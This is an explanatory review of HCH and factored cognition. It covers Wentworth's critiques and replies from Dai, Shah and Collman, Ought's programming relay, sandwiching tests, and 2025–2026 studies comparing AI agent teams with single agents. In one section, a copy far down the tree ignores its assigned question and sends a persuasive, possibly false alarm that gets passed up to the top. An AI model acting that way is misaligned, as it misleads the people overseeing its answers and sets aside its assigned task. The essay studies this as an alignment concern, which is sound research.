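Dai agreed that prices carry information, but added that people with conflicting interests also misstate their prices, which prevents some good trades. In the institutions Wentworth drew on, everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own contribution, so Dai asked how he could know that credit assignment would remain hard without that motive. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where nearly everyone seemed to want the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that people act partly by reflex when they hide evidence against their own answers and blame other people's parts of the work, and that imitations of people would have the same reflexes.

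The startups are good evidence that shared goals are not enough, but 20 specialists differ from 20 copies of one person. Two copies of the engineer in Wentworth's web-page story would not have misunderstood each other. Replacing specialists with copies removes some interface problems, but it also removes the specialists' knowledge. If Hugh has never studied contract law, none of his copies knows it either, and a copy with a legal question has 15 minutes to learn the subject.

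### How a persuasive error could reach the top

Wentworth also described a failure that could happen even if every copy meant well. A copy far down the tree ignores its question and replies with an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive enough, the copies above pass it on, whether or not it is true.

A message from the bottom level reaches the top answer only if ten people in turn accept it. If each person accepts it with a probability of 50%, it gets through about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). At 90%, it gets through 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A bigger tree also produces more such messages, so the few that reach the top will tend to be extremely persuasive.

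This selection is harmful only when the persuasive messages are not also the true ones. If the copies can test a claim by experiment or calculation, the same process may favor true messages. A commenter therefore suggested putting the people in HCH in a science laboratory, and Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if they could run experiments. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed that the selection of messages could become a major problem, but he didn't think there was strong real-world evidence that it would be enough by itself to make teams worthless.

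Keeping every copy strictly to its question would prevent misleading alarms, but it would also stop a copy from acting when it notices that its question is the wrong one. In a later discussion of AI agents, one reader argued that bureaucracies function because staff can ignore a bad division of the work and do what is useful.

### One protocol for every copy

Shah expected HCH to do better than human bureaucracies because he pictured the AI as trained to do its task, without the other desires that people bring to work. He also thought that identical copies would have less office politics. Wentworth replied that an AI built to imitate people would also imitate how they usually behave in bureaucracies.

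Another of Shah's reasons was that developers could work out one elaborate protocol, a set of rules for dividing and combining work, and use it for every copy. If a protocol takes ten hours to learn, an organization's 2,047 employees would need a total of 20,470 hours to learn it. A model could learn it once, and every copy would start out knowing it. Wentworth accepted this argument and said that if the hopes for HCH depend on such protocols, the protocols should be central to the proposals, and testing them on people should be a high priority.

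Shah also thought that size might make a difference. If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, copies. He expected the approximation to be fairly poor, but such a tree could use strategies unavailable to any human organization. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend almost any proposal by suggesting that everything changes at some enormous scale.

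Shah then conceded that size is a reason for optimism only if each enlargement brings at least a slight improvement. Over 100 rounds of enlargement, answers that got 1% better each round on some scale would end up 2.7 times as good as the first (1.01¹⁰⁰), while answers that got 1% worse each round would end up 37% as good (0.99¹⁰⁰). The case for very large trees therefore depends on whether one person with two helpers who work briefly does better than the same person alone, and whether this remains true when the helpers have helpers.

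Another reader thought that a tree of 10³⁰ cooperative copies could plausibly solve any problem. Wentworth replied that some versions of HCH can do so trivially, but in a useless way. Each person could follow a simple rule, like a transistor in a computer, and together they could run a powerful AI program. None of them would need to understand the program, so their good intentions would be no reason to trust its answers.

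### What free labor cannot supply

Dai's last question to Wentworth was why shared goals and unlimited free labor would not be enough to overcome the problems of human organizations. Dai was skeptical of HCH himself, but he thought Wentworth either was overconfident or hadn't explained his position. Another commenter suggested devoting 90% or even 99% of the labor to designing incentives, monitoring the copies and training them to reason better. Wentworth answered that HCH would have to do that work too, and that the work looked about as hard as alignment.

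Wentworth had given a fuller answer to Joe Collman, a reader, in the comments under *The Plan*. Collman thought that bureaucratic failings would make HCH inefficient, which matters little when labor is free, but not necessarily wrong. Instead of splitting a difficult question, he said, Hugh could forward it whole to many teams of copies, which would try different approaches and criticize each other's work.

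Repetition of this kind corrects random errors but not errors that all the copies share. If each copy answers 10% of questions wrongly at random, a majority vote among three copies is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If Hugh gets a question wrong because he holds a false belief, all three copies get it wrong and the vote does not help. Wentworth's reply was about shared errors. If Hugh cannot tell real expertise from prestigious fakery, he probably cannot tell which of his copies' advisers can, a problem he shares with anyone who hires an expert. And if the question Hugh writes down does not capture what he wanted to know, nobody below him can find that out by working harder on it.

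Collman pointed out that copies could ask the person above them for context, which a later version called strong HCH would allow. This helps when a copy notices that the question is ambiguous. He also proposed replacing Hugh with a hand-picked team of careful researchers. Wentworth objected that if the answer to every problem is that the humans will handle it, the proposal relies on a long unwritten list of things they have to get right. He said its supporters should write that list in advance. Collman replied that if anyone could write the list, HCH would hardly need the humans.

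Wentworth's demand is too strong, because no research group could meet it, and he admitted that people face the same difficulty with their own reasoning. But he had reason to hold HCH to a higher standard than ordinary research. An accurate simulation of researchers working normally for a long time should do at least as well as the researchers would. HCH divides the work into short pieces, so its supporters have to show that nothing important is lost. Pointing to HCH's free labor answers Dai's question only for losses that more work can repair.

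### Where Wentworth expects copies to be useful

Wentworth objects to HCH's structure, not to copying people, which he called a potential game changer. In *The Plan* he said simulating people who work on alignment for a long time seemed basically sound, and he was glad others were pursuing it. He wasn't working on it himself, mainly because he didn't expect machine learning to imitate people accurately enough before dangerous AI arrived.

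When Wentworth pictured HCH as a tree of copies of himself, he imagined that the copies would mostly refuse to take part. He thought they would do fine in something more like a simulated society, with small teams working in person, forums for teams to communicate, and bounties for solving problems. He told Shah that a small team of Johns would do far better than he could alone. But he distrusted what he imagined, because most people probably believe that an organization of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and he thought most of them were wrong.

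A reader asked Wentworth whether a person could judge an arbitrarily complex mathematical argument by listening to a well-structured debate between superintelligent AIs. He said he had far more hope for this than for anything that touches the real world. Mathematicians state their assumptions explicitly, so someone can often check one step of a proof without knowing why anyone wanted the theorem.

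Hugh would have a harder time with an unfamiliar practical question. If he splits it in his first 15 minutes, he is in the same position as the managers in Wentworth's 2023 plan who pick their divisions in advance.

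## Tests of splitting problems among people and among AI instances

In *Factored Cognition*, the overview page of the project whose failure Wentworth had predicted, Ought asks whether people can solve difficult problems through small contributions from helpers who don't know the big picture. Factored cognition means repeatedly splitting a hard thinking task into small, self-contained subtasks. HCH takes this idea to its limit, but Ought began with something much simpler.

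### The relay

Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. One of the easier puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor before a new player took over both, until someone got an answer the website accepted. Ought thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle.

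The players started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The four successes took 30, 40, 70 and 100 minutes, against estimated solo times of 27, 24, 30 and 60 minutes. The total was 240 minutes instead of 141, or 1.7 times as long. The other 44 hours produced no accepted answer, though one chain's answer was off by only 0.00000001. Many chains also ended early. The 48 hours amount to 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per puzzle, and a single programmer might have needed just as long.

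The longest chain had 41 players, and its failure can't be explained that way. Its puzzle was about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighboring digits differ by one. The program kept a record of the digits it had used, but one line marked the first digit as unused. The program would therefore have rejected 9876543210, a valid number in which 9 appears only at the start. The players made substantial progress on the rest of the program, but the faulty line was still there at the end. To find it, someone had to understand both the puzzle and a long program in ten minutes.

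One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and said that reading the material sometimes took the whole turn. This player made the most progress when somebody had left a well-defined job. For a puzzle about prime numbers, the job was to write a routine that quickly checks whether a number is prime. A programmer can do that in ten minutes without knowing what the routine is for.

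Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than solo work on puzzles like these. It had not rigorously compared the two, and its players were spread thinly. They might also have improved with practice, as some had already started to label notes that later players could skip. One of the organizers said afterwards that they couldn't tell whether the problem lay in the puzzles, the teams or the software.

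Wentworth was less cautious, writing in his 2022 post that the players had "utterly failed" to factor the problems well. He said turns lasted about five minutes, but he wasn't sure of the number. A participant had told him that people kept repeating each other's work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. Such a success is no evidence for factoring. According to Ought's records, though, players solved another puzzle by building on earlier work, so the participant's account doesn't cover every case.

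Wentworth also wrote that he had foreseen the failure in the summer of 2019, when Christiano told him about an upcoming experiment. The relay had already ended in November 2018, though Ought may not have published the results yet. Wentworth may have been thinking of the experiments Ought was running in 2019 with Mosaic, a program that let users break questions into a tree of subquestions.

Rohin Shah's forecast is easier to date, because he quoted a comment he had written before anyone played. He expected a hard puzzle about cubes to take more than 50 times as long in relay as it would take him alone, if anyone solved it at all. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, and that the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer. Shah was still more hopeful about HCH than Wentworth was. He thought 30-minute turns would have worked better. If catching up takes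 eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work and a 30-minute turn leaves 22.

The relay was a chain, whereas HCH is a tree. Each relay player could read the original puzzle and everything earlier players had left, and had to work out where to continue. A copy of Hugh receives only a question, so it has less to read but may be unable to tell that the question is badly chosen. An answer from the bottom of the ten-level tree passes through ten people, compared with 40 handovers in the longest relay. The relay is good evidence about how much handing over unfinished work hurts performance, but much weaker evidence about whether people can write good subquestions for helpers who see nothing else.

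### Non-experts working with a model

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a different kind of test, called sandwiching. Non-experts work with an AI model and try to match experts on a task, and the experimenters use the experts' answers only for scoring. The model is "sandwiched" because it is more capable in that field than the non-experts but less capable than the experts.

Wentworth loved the idea but thought he already knew the outcome. He expected a business owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better contract than an ordinary owner and a lawyer together. Clients and lawyers have had this problem for centuries, along with strong financial reasons to solve it. His prediction is plausible, but the ordinary owner and the lawyer can do worse than the expert owner and still do far better than the ordinary owner alone.

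Researchers at Anthropic published the first test in 2022. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects and questions about long texts they had too little time to read. They did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it, but remained below expert level. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that only the models could read. Human judges who followed the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple baseline without debate.

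Both results count against a strong reading of Wentworth's prediction, because people made good use of knowledge they didn't have. Neither involved a task as open-ended as writing a contract, where the client may not know what to ask for. They also don't test factored cognition. As a commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out, sandwiching allows any method that gets good results, and the participants never had to split a question into self-contained parts.

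*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) put AI models in both roles, testing a Google system on 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science. Two versions of the system, built on different models, proved 54% and 55% of the theorems. The researchers then had one model critique the other's proof eight times. If it judged the proof correct at least five times, the researchers submitted that proof, and otherwise they submitted the critic's own. This raised the score to 71%, compared with 77.3% for a perfect judge. The critic had to rely on its own knowledge because it never saw the reference proofs. But it was about as good at the task as the model that wrote the proof, while the client in Wentworth's example knows far less than the lawyer.

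Another commenter on his post expected sandwiching to be useful only for a limited time. In chess, computers were at first weaker than people, then human-computer teams were strongest, and eventually the human partner only made the computer's moves worse. Once no expert can outperform the model, sandwiching has no standard for scoring results.

### One agent compared with several

An AI agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as web search and reacting to what it finds. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent handed out subtasks and combined the results. In the third, the agents discussed the task as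 equals, and the fourth had a lead agent plus some discussion. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total, so each team member got fewer rounds.

| Task | One agent (% solved) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |
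| Terminal commands | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but that average includes a gain of 81% in finance and a loss of 70% in Minecraft. The table slightly overstates the teams' performance because it shows the best of four designs, chosen after the results were known. The small differences in software repair and terminal commands are also weak evidence, because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each type.

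The researchers read the agents' work to see what caused the differences. A single agent given a financial question searched the news, then the company's filings, going through its sources one by one, and didn't cover enough of them. A team put one agent on news and regulation, one on filings and one on the company's operations, and the lead agent combined what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a wall from a rock called diorite looked up the recipe, moved six blocks to the crafting grid and made the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

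This fits Wentworth's view that the problem determines where the good divisions lie. The finance result is a clear success for splitting, but human analysts already divide financial research this way, and Wentworth had exempted problems with an obvious split from his prediction about Ought. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks. They sorted the teams' errors using Cemri and colleagues' earlier catalogue of 14 ways that teams of agents fail. Its main groups are poor specifications, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking. Wentworth's essays would lead us to expect unclear requests and mismatched assumptions even among agents without career incentives.

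Teams and single agents given the same number of rounds do not use quite the same amount of compute. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, to perform as well as one agent. The losses in Minecraft are therefore stronger evidence against teams, and the size of their gain in finance is less certain.

### Discussion compared with more attempts

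Five copies of a model get five chances to find an answer, which helps even if they never communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies to separate this benefit from the benefit of working together. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a model that answered once, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models given several attempts or a matched budget.

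In Choi and colleagues (2025), one copy of a model answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average, and a vote among five copies got 74.7%. When the five copies went on to discuss their answers, the score fell to 71.5%. Discussion also uses a lot of tokens. Suppose a model's prompt and its answer are equally long, and five copies each answer twice, reading the other four's answers in between. That makes ten attempts plus 20 readings, each using half as many tokens as an attempt, so the same tokens would be enough for 20 independent attempts.

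A simple model explains how discussion can lower the score. Say 75% of the copies start out right, and a round of discussion converts 20% of those who are wrong but also 10% of those who are right. The share with the right answer becomes

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5%.

With these rates, discussion helps a group that starts below two-thirds and hurts one that starts above it. This is a mild version of Wentworth's worry about persuasive errors, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

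The evidence is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than repeated attempts by one model at comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A design in which later models combine the answers of earlier ones gained 2.7 points. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested both methods on the same set of questions with a different setup, neither beat repeated attempts using the same number of tokens, and debate scored 1.5 points lower. Differences this small could easily depend on the model. Every agent in these tests received the whole question, so the tests measure whether communication between agents helps and don't address splitting the problem.

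Talking should matter more when each agent holds different evidence, as specialists do, because agents with the same information can at most help each other reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore also ran a test in which the agents had to pool separate pieces of evidence to choose among four options. The debating agents did worse than random guessing, and worse than agents who received messages with unrelated content. The test covered only one model and one type of task, but the interface failure is striking because the group had the evidence and could not combine it.

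Two studies of more practical reasoning also favor single agents. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela used questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a film was born. Single agents matched or beat teams with the same number of thinking tokens. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when one agent can no longer make good use of all the material it is given, which may partly explain why teams did well in finance. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team that separated planning from execution. The team used two to three times the compute but only tied the single agent, at 73.9% each.

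Larger teams eventually run into the overhead that Brooks described for programmers. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This doesn't show that eight agents build the best applications, because token use doesn't measure quality.

### Proofs and programs that come apart cleanly

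Splitting works much better when the parts have exact specifications. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs along with formal proofs that they meet their specifications. It divides the work into subgoals and gives them to several agents. The researchers asked how many model calls one run should use before it is better to start a second, independent run. The answer was about 22 calls for agents working in sequence and about 1,200 with subgoals.

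This is probably the best evidence here for factored cognition. A formal subgoal lists the assumptions the solver may use and the statement to prove, and a computer can check the result. It is self-contained, like the primality test in the relay. But people had already written an exact specification for the whole program, and writing such a specification is what Wentworth's clients find so hard.

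Lin and colleagues designed *Stellar Colosseum* for proofs in ordinary mathematical language, where the boundaries are less exact. Before splitting a problem, the system develops competing strategies and looks for flaws in them until one is stable enough that each unresolved claim can be assigned to a section of the proof. It then graphs which sections depend on which. Each solver receives its own subproblem and the finished sections it needs, and a reviewer checks the result. A final review covers the whole proof.

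The final review is necessary because sections that look correct separately can fail together. One section may use another's result under the wrong assumptions, or a definition may change between sections. The same problem arises when one copy of Hugh takes "costs" to include tax and another takes it to exclude tax. The system can revise its outline after the final review. But when a section fails its own review, the system retries the same subproblem, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated failure may mean the problem was divided in the wrong place.

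With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system proved 54.0% of the 300 theorems, compared with 30.3% for the model alone, but the researchers did not give the model alone an equal amount of compute. Gemini 3.1 DeepThink, a related model that spends longer on each problem, reached 52.0% without the system, so much of the gain may come from spending longer on each problem. The design also differs from HCH. It spends many rounds on the whole problem before dividing it, and it passes failed attempts and criticisms of them on to later rounds, whereas Hugh has 15 minutes and starts with only what is in the question.

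### Research by teams of agents

Teams of AI agents have now produced important mathematics. On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind released proofs of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture and of a related result. The conjecture is a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of certain number systems. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Cogentic, a system that coordinates several agents, produced the proofs with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. DeepMind checked the main theorems in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Radar Digital gives no details of how the agents divided the work. They could have split it into many small subtasks, or a few agents could each have understood the whole problem. The proofs would support factored cognition only if the agents Cogentic coordinated worked on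 small subtasks.

The same uncertainty applies to a larger effort at OpenAI. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a large swarm of agents proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. The Lean proof runs to about 230,000 lines. No agent could have written that in 15 minutes, so a lot of work must have been combined. But we can't tell from the number of agents how much each one knew. The same notes credit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a far more famous problem, to the mathematician Alpöge working with Claude, so a breakthrough doesn't by itself show that a large team was needed.

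It is clearer how another DeepMind project organized its work. Kohli (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, describes teams of agents that designed programs for quantum computers. The best new program for a type of arithmetic was 290 times better than earlier ones, and simulations relevant to fusion improved by a factor of 11. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper*, explains that separate teams pursued their own ideas on each problem, then shared results, partial progress and dead ends through wikis and organized conferences.

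This looks much more like the society of small teams and forums that Wentworth imagined for copies of himself than like HCH. The teams didn't have to agree at the start on how to divide the problem, and an agent could learn about a failed attempt without knowing to ask about it. Lean also checked whether each program was correct and how many computing resources it would need, so a persuasive but wrong design could waste another team's time but could not pass the check.
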